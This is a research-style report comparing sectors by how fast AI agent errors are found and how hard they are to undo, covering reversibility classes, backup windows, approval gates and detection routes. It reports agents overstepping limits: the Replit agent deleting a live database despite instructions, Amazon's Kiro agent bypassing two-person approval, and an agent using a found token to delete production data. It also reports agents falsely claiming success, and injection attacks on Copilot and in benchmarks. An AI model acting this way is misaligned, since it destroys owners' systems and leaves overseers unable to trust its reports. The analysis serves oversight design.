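# Ranking Sectors by How Fast AI Agent Errors Are Found and How Hard They Are to Undo

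## What agents do in the five sectors, and what counts as an error

An AI agent is software that uses a generative AI model, usually a large language model, to plan a task and then carries it out by operating other software. For example, an agent can open an accounting system and pay an invoice, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about it. Businesses now run agents in finance, healthcare administration, software operations, legal filing and logistics, where they can make errors such as paying the wrong account or deleting the wrong database. The damage depends a good deal on how long an error goes unnoticed and how much of its effect people can still reverse once they notice it. Both vary between sectors, and often between actions within a sector.

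### Agents and tool calls

Definitions of an agent differ, but this report uses the term for an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code, sending payments or submitting forms. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, says that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency, NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Its questions cover only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. That limit suits a comparison of errors, because a system that only reads and summarises leaves nothing to undo.

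A tool is a function that another program makes available to the model, such as "look up a customer" or "send a payment". Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and a schema that lists its inputs and their formats. To call a tool, the model supplies the tool's name and a value for each input. The surrounding software passes these to the server that hosts the tool, and the server performs the action and returns a result. The server must validate the inputs, and it returns an error if, for example, a date has the wrong format or a number is outside the permitted range. The model can then correct the value and try again.

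A correctly formatted value that belongs to the wrong customer will pass those checks unless the server also compares it with something else, such as the customer's name. This is an ordinary way for agents to fail. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, groups errors in choosing a tool and filling in its inputs as one of six clusters of failure.

### Errors, attacks and bad advice

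An agent error is a wrong action that an agent takes without an attacker causing it. One example in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025, during a code freeze and after repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry also includes an attack, which doesn't count as an agent error. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, though nobody documented harm to a customer.

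Mixing attacks with agent errors would distort the measurements. An attacker chooses the target, has reasons to hide the result, and will often prefer actions that the victim cannot reverse. The time it takes to discover an attack is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a company would notice its own agent's error.

Wrong text that a person then acts on is also different from an agent error. If a lawyer copies an invented citation from a chatbot into a brief and files it, the lawyer took the action and had a chance to check first. Kumar and colleagues code such events separately. Of their 487 records, 36 fall under human action on a model's output and 380 under agent action. They also count 92 failures that no adversary triggered, 87 of them with real harm. The 92 may not all be agent errors, because the registry records who acted separately from whether there was an adversary.

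Some cases are borderline. Suppose an agent prepares an insurance claim, a clerk clicks "approve" without reading it, and the agent submits it. This still counts as an agent error, since the agent took the action. The approval step was an approval gate, a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent, and it failed. Actions outside an agent's authority count too, although IMDA lists them apart from merely erroneous ones, because it hardly matters to the people affected whether the agent misread its task or exceeded it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such action at Amazon. While assigned to fix a bug with an engineer's elevated access, the company's Kiro agent got around the rule that two people must approve any production change, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours.

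### The five sectors

The comparison covers actions that change a record, move money or goods, or alter a running system, but not the professional judgement behind them.

| Sector | Typical agent actions | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Placing trades, sending payments, posting bookkeeping entries | Investment advice that a person then follows |
| Healthcare administration | Assigning billing codes to a visit, submitting claims, requesting prior authorization (an insurer's consent before treatment), sending referrals | Diagnosis and treatment |
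| Software operations (DevOps) | Deploying new versions, changing or deleting databases, granting and revoking access rights | Code that nobody has deployed |
| Legal filing | Submitting documents to a court's electronic docket, entering deadlines in a calendar, paying court fees | Legal research, and drafts that a lawyer reviews and files |
| Logistics | Reordering stock, dispatching vehicles, booking carriers, filing customs entries | Driving vehicles and operating warehouse robots |

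Action types are a better unit for scoring than sectors, because errors within one sector can differ in how hard they are to undo. An action type is a class of actions with the same effect and the same route to correction. In finance, for example, an accountant can correct a bookkeeping entry with another entry, while a payment may be impossible to recover. Wang and colleagues give another reason to look beyond the sector and the choice of model. They conclude from 695 incidents that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how an organisation has deployed the agent. The same model can fail differently on the same task under a different set-up.

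Agent deployment varies by organisation size and business function. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports on McKinsey's yearly survey, found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year before. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. The shares for single business functions are much lower. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which covers the same survey, 12 percent of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 10 percent in software engineering, and 5 percent in each of three other functions: risk, legal and compliance; strategy and corporate finance; and supply chain or inventory management.

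These functions match the five sectors only roughly (a compliance department does much more than file court papers), and none corresponds to healthcare administration. The closest figure for healthcare is older and only loosely related. McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* reports that in mid-2025, 14 percent of healthcare respondents were scaling agents in knowledge management.

Software operations is also where requirements for human approval are changing most visibly. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Of the respondents, 56 percent already let certain production changes go ahead on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. The July figure was 75 percent. The drop is probably partly due to differences in who responded, but the figure was above half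 in both months.

### One wrong identifier in five sectors

An agent might fill in a form correctly except for one identifier, a number that is in the right format but belongs to someone or something else.

In finance, the identifier might be the payee's account number. Under Maine's version of the American law on bank transfers, in the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*, a payment order for a nonexistent account cannot take effect, so that error does no lasting harm. If the account exists but belongs to someone other than the named payee, the receiving bank may rely on the number unless it knows of the mismatch, and it has no duty to check. The sender may learn of the mistake only when the intended payee asks for the money.

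Money sent to the wrong account may not be recoverable. In Britain, the payer's bank must make a reasonable effort to recover it but is not liable for the loss, according to the FCA, the financial regulator. According to Nationwide's *I’ve paid the wrong account*, the large lender contacts the recipient's bank within 2 working days, and that bank then has 18 working days to respond, but Nationwide doesn't guarantee that the customer will get the money back. A customer who spots the error within a minute can still wait four weeks and recover nothing. If the bank made the mistake, it must refund the full amount, so recovery may depend on whether the agent was working for the customer or the bank.

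A case from software operations ended better, partly by luck. An agent found an access token on a customer's machine and used it to delete the storage volume holding the customer's production database on the hosting platform Railway. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request had valid credentials, so the platform's API carried it out immediately, with no way to undo it. The same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have waited 48 hours. Railway did recover the data, and it has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Errors like this are usually found quickly, because an application soon stops working without its database.

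Courts also tend to learn of errors quickly. When a document enters the federal electronic filing system, the judges and parties in the case receive a notice, according to the Faculty of Federal Advocates' *Tricks of the Trade*. If the filer enters the wrong case number, the notice goes to people in an unrelated case, who have reason to object. The filer cannot delete the document. In the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, the clerk's office removes it and the filer submits it again, but the court's *I made a mistake, such as filing in the wrong case* warns that deadlines will not be extended automatically.

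So the same mistake takes a few minutes to fix on an ordinary day but may forfeit the whole claim on the last day of a limitation period. Judges sometimes excuse such mistakes. FindLaw describes a case in which the Seventh Circuit treated a complaint as timely even though the computer had rejected it for a wrong docket number.

In healthcare administration, an insurer that checks the member number against the patient's name and birth date can reject a mismatched claim, and the clinic resubmits it. A referral under the wrong patient's number is more serious. The specialist's office receives a referral for someone who does not need it, while the patient who does need it hears nothing and may assume there is an ordinary waiting list. Resending the referral takes a minute, but it cannot undo weeks of delay or any decline in the patient's health during that time.

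If a logistics agent puts the wrong product number on a reorder, the buyer will notice when the pallets arrive, at the latest, and may be able to return the goods. The tariff code on a customs entry determines the duty, and a wrong one can pass at the border and surface only in a later audit. By then the agent may have used the same code on hundreds of shipments.

### Why frequency and severity are not enough

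Risk assessments usually multiply how likely an error is by how bad it would be. IMDA uses likelihood and impact in this way and lists reversibility as a factor in impact. It does not list time to discovery, though it does not present the list as complete.

Errors that are equally frequent and equally large can lead to very different losses, as an invented example shows. At each of two firms, an agent saves a wrong account number for a supplier and then pays that supplier $500 every working day. One firm checks its payments daily, the other after every 20 working days. Suppose the bank recovers 80 percent of any payment reported on the same day and nothing after that. The first firm finds the error after one payment and loses $100. The second finds it after 20 payments and loses $9,600, which is nineteen payments in full and a fifth of the last one.

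Agents make this worse than a single form would, because their later actions build on earlier ones. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) says that failures in finance, treatment protocols and delivery routing can compound across several actions before anyone detects them. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps then order far too much or too little stock.

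How quickly errors are found and how hard they are to undo also determine which kind of oversight can work. A review after the fact helps only while somebody can still act on what it finds. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it should get before execution. That seems right, but it requires knowing what is repairable, and the name of an action is a poor guide. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives deleting data as an example of an irreversible action. On Railway, the same deletion was reversible for 48 hours through one route and not at all through the other. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that an agent's permission to use a tool doesn't show whether an action can be undone either.

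Errors are least worrying when they are found quickly and are easy to undo. If a new software version breaks the login page, for example, alarms go off and an engineer restores the previous version. Good monitoring provides most of the protection in such cases, and having a person approve every release would add delay for little benefit.

Some errors are found quickly but are hard to undo, such as those in a payment to a stranger or a court filing made on the last possible day. Faster detection mostly prevents repeats of these errors and does little to remedy the first one. To save the money or the claim, a check has to come before the agent acts.

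Some errors are slow to be found but easy to reverse. An accountant may take months to notice a bookkeeping entry in the wrong category, then correct it in a minute. Periodic audits can handle such errors as long as they can still be corrected when found, but often they can't. For example, if permanent deletion is delayed by 48 hours, a deleted volume that nobody tries to open until the third day can no longer be recovered.

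The worst errors are both slow to be found and hard to undo, and an action that looks harmless can cause one. Dayos, a software company whose practice IMDA describes, scores its IT tickets by severity, reversibility and whether human review is realistic. Sixty percent of tickets, including password resets and access requests, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Dayos regards every action in this group as reversible. But if the agent gives an employee access to the wrong payroll folder, the employee has little reason to report it, and the audit may not sample that ticket. The company can revoke the access when it finds the error, but it can't undo the disclosure of salaries the employee has already seen.

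## How to judge whether an error can be undone

To score how hard an error is to undo, an assessor first identifies everything the action changed. This includes what other people learned or did as a result, such as the salaries an employee read in the wrong payroll folder. The assessor then determines whether anyone can restore the earlier state, how long that stays possible and what it costs.

Restoration means returning the affected thing to its exact earlier state. If that is impossible, compensation may still make up for the effect in another way, such as a refund. Residue is the harm that remains after the best available correction.

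### Exact restoration and the five classes

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already be able to restore that state without help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

An action can meet some of these conditions and fail the others. An audit log may record what an agent overwrote, but the agent may not have permission to restore it. If an agent publishes a wrong price, the shop can restore the old web page from a copy, but this doesn't undo any orders already placed at that price. Whether an error can be undone also depends on who is trying to undo it, since a database administrator can often restore data that an agent can't.

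Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Reading a row in a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, before any outsider sees the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
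| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an open-ended effort | Revoking an employee's access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Emailing a customer list to a stranger | Never act without explicit permission |

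An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an action that nobody has classified counts as R4. The class depends on the inputs as well as the tool, because a database tool may only read data in one call and delete it in the next. Even a query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, may run a function that changes something.

R3 is a slightly awkward class because it groups all changes to access rights and system availability, some of which an administrator could reverse in a minute, with physical changes that might take weeks to repair.

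Researchers also disagree about which actions count as compensable. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme with four classes and counts a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. A correction is good enough for a wrong meeting time, but it doesn't help when a stranger has already read a customer list. Waghmare and Sufi's stricter rule is safer as a default, but it treats some trivial messages as permanent harm.

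### How well the classes hold up

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. R4 accounts for 57 percent of the 203 tools that can change something. The classifications are draft judgments, made with AI assistance, about the broadest effect of each tool. The counts don't measure how often agents cause permanent effects, since agents may call some R4 tools far more often than others.

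The protocol also lets developers label their tools, for example as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi used a fixed rule to convert these labels into classes, then compared them with the classes they had assigned themselves for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, or about a quarter. Some differences were unavoidable because no combination of labels converts to R2. For 20 tools, an agent would go ahead under the developer's labels but ask first under Waghmare and Sufi's classes, and for 41 tools the reverse was true. Nobody has established which classification is right in these cases.

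The classes are hard to apply consistently. Sufi rated 148 tools from a sample of 150 and agreed with the draft class for 75, rating 67 higher and six lower. The check was not independent, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, and those were the hardest to agree on. Weighting each class by its share of all 536 tools would raise agreement from 51 to about 74 percent.

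The reviewer's labels matched the draft's very unevenly, partly because the two made different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. Sufi kept 30 of the 34 sampled R4 tools in R4, but only one of the 31 R1 tools in R1. Of the other 30, 15 moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. "Restorable" is therefore the least reliable label. This is a problem because it is also the label that lets an agent change things without asking.

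Waghmare and Sufi also tested approval gates, using 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public benchmarks. They worked out where a gate based on their classes would have paused the model. Of these runs, 949 contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. Their gate would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler gate that requires approval before every change would have paused 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their gate would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler gate.

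The improvement depends on how the better gate classifies web page fetches. It treats a fetch as a possible leak once the agent has read data, because the request itself can carry information out. If fetches count as ordinary reading, the result falls back to 18 of 29. The test is also weak evidence about agent errors, since all 29 actions were attacks. Nobody reran the agents with the gate in place, so the test can't show whether people would have refused the harmful actions or what the agents would have done next.

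Waghmare and Sufi also tried some recoveries on small test files and databases, and the results of several depended on details that a class doesn't capture. In Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, the documented way to undo a saved change normally worked. But if the change completed a merge of two versions, undoing it restored the files and lost the record of the merge in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered unsaved text from a richer editor. They had put database updates in R4, but an update was reversible when the test software had saved the old values beforehand.

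### The reversal window

The reversal window is the time after an action during which a rule, contract or technical system still allows someone to undo it. Some windows last a fixed time, such as the 48 hours for which Railway now keeps a deleted volume. Others last until a particular event. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that can cancel an order until the seller ships it, and after that has to return the goods.

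Detection latency is the time from an error until someone able to act on it knows about it. An error should count as reversible only if its detection latency plus the time needed to start the reversal is shorter than the window for undoing it. This comparison is the report's own synthesis, not an established measure.

Suppose a company backs up its database server at 2 a.m. every night and keeps each backup for seven days. At noon on a Monday, an agent mistakenly deletes a database of supplier contracts. The last backup that contains the contracts is then ten hours old, and the system will erase it at 2 a.m. the following Monday. So the window for undoing the deletion is six days and 14 hours, a little less than the seven days the backup policy suggests.

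If someone notices the deletion on Tuesday, an engineer can restore everything except the entries from the ten hours before it. If no one notices until 9 a.m. the following Monday, none of the company's seven backups will contain the contracts.

Whether staff notice a deletion before the backup expires depends largely on how often they use the database. If they open it every working day, they will nearly always notice in time. If they open it once every 30 days and the deletion happens at a random time between openings, they will notice in time in only about 22 percent of cases. Keeping backups for 35 days would cover all of these cases, even if the agent were no more accurate.

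The deletion belongs in R3 while a good backup exists, because a person has to restore the data, and in R4 once the backup is gone. A score should therefore give both classes and the time when the error moves from one to the other. For an order, that might be when the parcel leaves the warehouse, and the scorer would have to estimate how soon that usually happens.

### What a reversal costs

Even within the window, undoing an error can be cheap or ruinous. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that irreversibility may be a continuum, on which the useful question is how much it would cost to reverse an effect. For an agent's error, the cost has four parts:

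- Labour is the time people spend tracing the error, correcting it and checking the result. For the deleted contracts, this might be half a day's work for two engineers.
- Downtime is the period in which nobody can use the affected system, goods or money. The purchasing department can't look up its prices until the contracts are back.
- Third parties may have relied on the action before anyone corrected it. A buyer who couldn't find a contract may have signed a new one at a higher price, and restoring the database won't cancel it.
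- Residue is whatever the correction leaves behind. Here it is the ten hours of missing entries, unless staff can type them in again from emails or paper.

Residue can be most of the harm, as with the salaries, but it can also be negligible. When Waghmare and Sufi deleted a table that an agent had added to a test database, an empty internal table sometimes stayed behind.

People often build on an agent's action, and undoing it can then do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, a colleague edited a document after the agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. A method that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's, as long as they had changed different paragraphs. In a similar database test, deleting the agent's table also destroyed a row that someone had added later. The database then looked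 exactly as it had at the start, so a check that only compares those two states would count this as a perfect recovery.

The cost of undoing an action also depends on how the reversal goes. Canonaco and colleagues, who work at JPMorgan, distinguish between the lowest cost of a route that might succeed and the highest cost of a route that is certain to succeed. In their shopping example, every step costs one unit except returning goods, which costs ten. After an order, the agent can get the item back in its cart for three units if the seller hasn't shipped it, and for 12 if the seller has. But each time the agent tries to put the item back in the cart, it may be sold out, and the agent then has to search again. Under the model's assumptions, the agent will eventually succeed, but the cost has no upper limit. Adding the item to the cart before ordering never costs more than one unit to undo.

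Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent may need human approval for any action without an acceptable upper limit on the cost of undoing it. It makes sense to use the upper limit for scoring too, because an estimate based on the least expensive remedy would make a payment look reversible whenever the recipient might willingly return the money. Their method requires a list of every possible outcome, which a business will rarely have, so it will usually have to rely on a contractual cap or the cost of past corrections.

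There are different ways to judge a task that involves several actions. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores the recovery path for an agent's planned actions from 0 to 1. A step loses part of its score if reversing it involves a loss such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible step scores 0. The path gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. This rightly keeps nine easy reversals from offsetting one permanent deletion, but it also gives ten cancellation fees the same score as one. It seems best to class the task by its worst step and add up the losses from all the steps.

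Blocking every action whose reversibility score falls below a threshold can make agents worse at completing their tasks. Kang and colleagues tested such a gate on simulated customer service with six models in three domains, and average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In retail, they fell for five of the six models. The scores measure whether the agent completed its task, so they don't measure how much harm the gate prevented. The results suggest that a low reversibility score shouldn't be the only reason to refuse an action that a customer wants.

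A better planner can't remove these costs after the fact. Zhai and colleagues point out that once an agent has taken an action that only compensation can correct, somebody has to bear the cost of compensating. They propose changing the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function or moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

### Why irreversible choices justify waiting

An irreversible action also removes the chance to decide later with better information. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this point for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In their example, as Sunstein describes it, the authorities must either preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging before they know the costs and benefits. If they preserve the forest, they can still choose to log it later, but once it is logged they can't get it back. They should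 therefore subtract the value of keeping that choice open from the expected benefits of logging.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that is about to delete an old dataset. Suppose deletion saves $1,000, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone needs the data, in which case deletion also causes a $5,000 loss. Deleting at once has an expected value of $500. Asking the data's owner first costs $50 in delay but reveals whether anyone needs the data. The agent then deletes it only in the 90 percent of cases where nobody does, which raises the expected value to $850.

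If the company could restore the data for free, deleting at once would be worth $900, because a mistake would only lose the company the $1,000 saving. Asking first would no longer be worthwhile. The chance of an error is the same in both cases, so whether the agent should wait depends only on whether the error can be undone.

However, the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on this kind of reasoning, notes that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty. If a clerk clicks "approve" without reading, an approval gate delays the action but doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

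Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where damage may grow while governments wait for better evidence. Sunstein stresses that both sides of a decision may involve irreversible losses. If an agent has a complaint ready on the last day of a limitation period, holding it overnight for review could forfeit the claim. The comparison should therefore include what becomes permanent if the agent does nothing.

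### Whether money can make good the loss

One could object that hardly anything belongs in R4, because the affected person would nearly always accept some sum of money for the loss. This is right for many business errors. If an agent pays an invoice late and the supplier loses $40 in interest, paying the supplier $40 fully compensates for the loss. Nobody can change the date of the original payment, but as Sunstein says, every loss is irreversible in that sense, because time runs in only one direction.

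The objection is weaker when the person has lost something other than money. Sunstein argues that some goods, such as an endangered species, differ in kind from money, although people trade them off against it. So it is reasonable to put a price on such a loss to compare it with others, as long as no one mistakes the price for a remedy. A patient whose illness got worse while a referral was lost may receive a settlement but will still be ill.

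Payment doesn't make every harm acceptable. Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, argues that some public policies are impermissible even if the government compensates the people who lose by them. An accidental error isn't a policy, but a company has adopted something very like one if it knows its agent will disclose some patients' records and leaves it running because settlements cost less than checks.

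Compensation can also fail for practical reasons. Someone has to identify the person affected, agree on an amount and pay it, and a patient who never hears of a missing referral can't ask for anything. Waghmare and Sufi's definition of R2 has a related weakness, because the party acting, not the person affected, has to accept the result as equivalent. A hospital may think an apology and a new appointment are enough when the patient doesn't. The scorer should ask what the person who bears the loss would accept.

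The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* defines irremediability by how easily the people affected could return to their earlier enjoyment of a right. It treats this separately from how grave the harm is and how many people it reaches. Scores for agent errors should also keep these separate. An agent that wrongly moves $10 million between two accounts of the same company has made a large error, but the company can reverse it the same day. If an agent sends a patient's diagnosis to the patient's employer, only one record is involved, but no payment can undo the disclosure.

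## How to measure how long an error goes unnoticed

To measure detection latency, an assessor needs to distinguish five moments: when the agent made the error, when the error first appeared somewhere people would ordinarily look, when someone able to act on it learned of it, when they traced it to the agent, and when they stopped it from doing further harm.

### From the error to its containment

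Suppose a bank's agent enters the wrong monthly fee for a business customer on 3 March. The error first becomes visible on 31 March, when the fee appears on the customer's statement. The customer calls on 14 April, but the clerk who answers can't change fees and passes the complaint to the accounts team, which reads it on 16 April. The team assumes that a colleague mistyped the fee. On 20 April the team sees in the logs that the agent entered the fee, and on 21 April it suspends the agent and corrects the fee.

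Detection latency is 44 days, from 3 March to 16 April. The call on 14 April doesn't end it, because the clerk couldn't do anything about the fee. The 28 days before the statement count because the agent may have been making the same mistake on other accounts during them. The bank could shorten that period by notifying customers whenever a fee changes.

A write-up of this incident might instead give 16 days (from the statement to detection), 5 days (from detection to containment) or 49 days (from start to finish). Published figures often mix these intervals. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) requires financial firms to measure an incident's duration from when it occurred to when they resolved it. If they can't tell when it occurred, they count from detection, or from the first record in their logs or other data if they learn that it began earlier.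 The bank's incident lasted 49 days under these rules if the logs show the agent's entry, but only 5 days if the bank can't date the error. A firm with poor records can therefore appear to have shorter incidents.

### Six routes of detection

| Route | When the error comes to light | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic alarm | Soon after a measured value crosses a limit | Nobody set a limit for this kind of error |
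| The agent's own report | At once, if the agent notices | The agent reports success anyway |
| A counterparty, such as a supplier or insurer | When it next handles the transaction | The error is in its favour |
| Reconciliation, which compares two records of the same thing | At the next scheduled comparison | The agent put the same wrong value in both |
| Audit | At the next review, often months later | The sample doesn't include the error |
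| The injured person | When the harm becomes noticeable | The person doesn't know that anyone made an error |

The agent's own report would be the easiest way to find errors if it were reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs from a customer-service benchmark, with models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In airline and retail tasks, agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of their failures, for instance by announcing a refund that the database did not contain. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3 percent. This suggests that agents make far fewer false claims of success when a second party can check the result, although telecom was the only domain that allowed such checks.

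A second AI model is a poor substitute for that party. Advani used five models to judge whether agents had succeeded. Given a false success and a real one, the best judge would have identified the false one at most 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83 percent on tasks that were not in its training data.

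Agents also have trouble noticing errors in what their tools return. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six models over 1,920 runs. When a tool returned an explicit error message, the agents treated the result as a problem 91 percent of the time. When it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, they did so 59 percent of the time. The 59 percent figure overstates their ability to detect errors, because they also reported problems in 27 percent of runs without a planted fault. Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference.

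Instructions seem to help more when a value is missing than when it is wrong. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), when a tool failed, agents made up a value or a reason for not giving one in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. They did this mostly when the tool's response didn't show that it had failed. Adding one sentence that named a failure state for the agent to report cut the rate to about a tenth.

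The best data on the slower routes concern people rather than AI agents. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of employees and managers defrauding their own organisations. Tips revealed 43 percent of the frauds, and almost a third of those tips came from customers and vendors. Internal audit found 15 percent and automated monitoring about 3 percent. But the frauds that automated monitoring caught had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 8 for account reconciliation, 12 for both tips and internal audit, 18 for external audit and 24 for notification by the police.

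These figures are only a rough guide to agent errors. Agent errors should be easier to find than fraud, because fraudsters nearly always conceal what they do and an agent that has simply made a mistake has no reason to. But most tips about fraud come from fellow employees, and an agent working alone at night has no colleagues to become suspicious.

A company that relies on reconciliation largely chooses how long errors go unnoticed. If it compares its ledger with the bank statement every 30 days, an error made at a random time waits 15 days on average and 30 at most, provided that the two records differ. An audit of a random 5 percent of an agent's actions has a 5 percent chance of including any particular one, so it will usually miss a one-off error. Audits are better at catching systematic faults. If a fault spoils 1 percent of actions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance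 of including at least one bad action, though the auditor still has to recognise it.

### Why alarms built for crashes miss plausible errors

Standard monitoring checks whether a system responds, how long it takes and how often it returns an error code. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the payment system still responds promptly with "200 OK", the web's code for a successful request, so no alarm goes off. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the systems that serve language models, calls failures "loud" if they produce a signal in standard monitoring and "silent" if they pass every health check but get the task wrong. Engineers fix loud failures because monitoring catches them, but silent ones persist and rarely enter incident records.

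*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company whose AI system answered questions from a collection of documents. A scheduled job changed the model that indexed the documents, but the system still encoded questions with the old model, so the encodings no longer matched. The search returned the usual number of documents, but they were irrelevant, and the system wrote fluent answers from them. This continued for nine days, until a user complained, because every part was working as far as monitoring could measure.

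A language model can turn an error message into something that looks like good work. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu operates. In one, a bug stored error messages where research notes belonged, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" that had never happened. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible".

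The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70 percent of them. For months, 67 of the checks had been running empty code, so they could only pass. These figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and the share caught by a person could be much lower where nobody reads the output so closely.

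In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in its other cloud services. Monitoring has probably improved since the data end in February 2024, when nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The data also cover the services that host models, not agents acting through them.

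Engineers can build alarms that check content, for example by flagging any invoice that is twice the supplier's usual amount. In Paul and Nandy's test system, checks on the output passed between components caught 73 percent of silent degradation. However, someone has to decide beforehand what a wrong value looks like, and a stricter limit produces more false alarms. Staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. At Microsoft, 11.0 percent of the incidents that monitors raised in the AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8 percent elsewhere.

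### Two studies of detection time

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 public incidents involving AI systems and estimated how long each took to detect. Nineteen (53 percent) were silent, meaning no alert went off and somebody found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

| Failure class | What fails | Incidents | Silent | Median detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
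| Infrastructure | Servers and the software that runs the model | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Integration | The connection between the model and other software | 10 | 40% | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance | Output that breaks a law or policy | 13 | 62% | 72 hours |
| Model drift | The model's output, which changes without the operator's knowledge | 4 | 50% | 120 hours |
| Evaluation | The tests and monitoring meant to reveal other failures | 5 | 100% | 720 hours |
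| All classes | | 36 | 53% | 72 hours |

The sample is small, and it comes from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and news reports, which favour severe cases. Bajaj assigned all the labels. A second person labelled the failure class of 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on every one, but did not check the detection times. Bajaj discloses that this person wrote a paper that Bajaj cites.

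There are other reasons to treat the hours with caution. The dataset also contains 14 composite incidents, which Bajaj says are not used for the frequency claims. But the results table lists 71 percent of the four real infrastructure incidents as severe. That percentage is impossible with four incidents but matches five out of seven, and there are seven infrastructure incidents when the composites are included. The medians may mix real and composite cases in the same way. Evaluation failures are silent by definition, so the 100 percent figure for them is not a finding. Many of the incidents also aren't agent errors. In one, a lawyer filed citations that ChatGPT had invented.

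The order of the classes at the fast end still holds. It makes sense that people notice a dead server within hours and a subtly wrong output only after days, and Paul and Nandy found the same pattern in a separate set of cases. They studied 150 incidents in systems with at least two AI components, 97 of them from open-source projects and 53 from companies. Silent degradation occurred in 51 percent of the incidents and took 4.2 days on average to detect, about 500 times as long as the 12 minutes for crashes.

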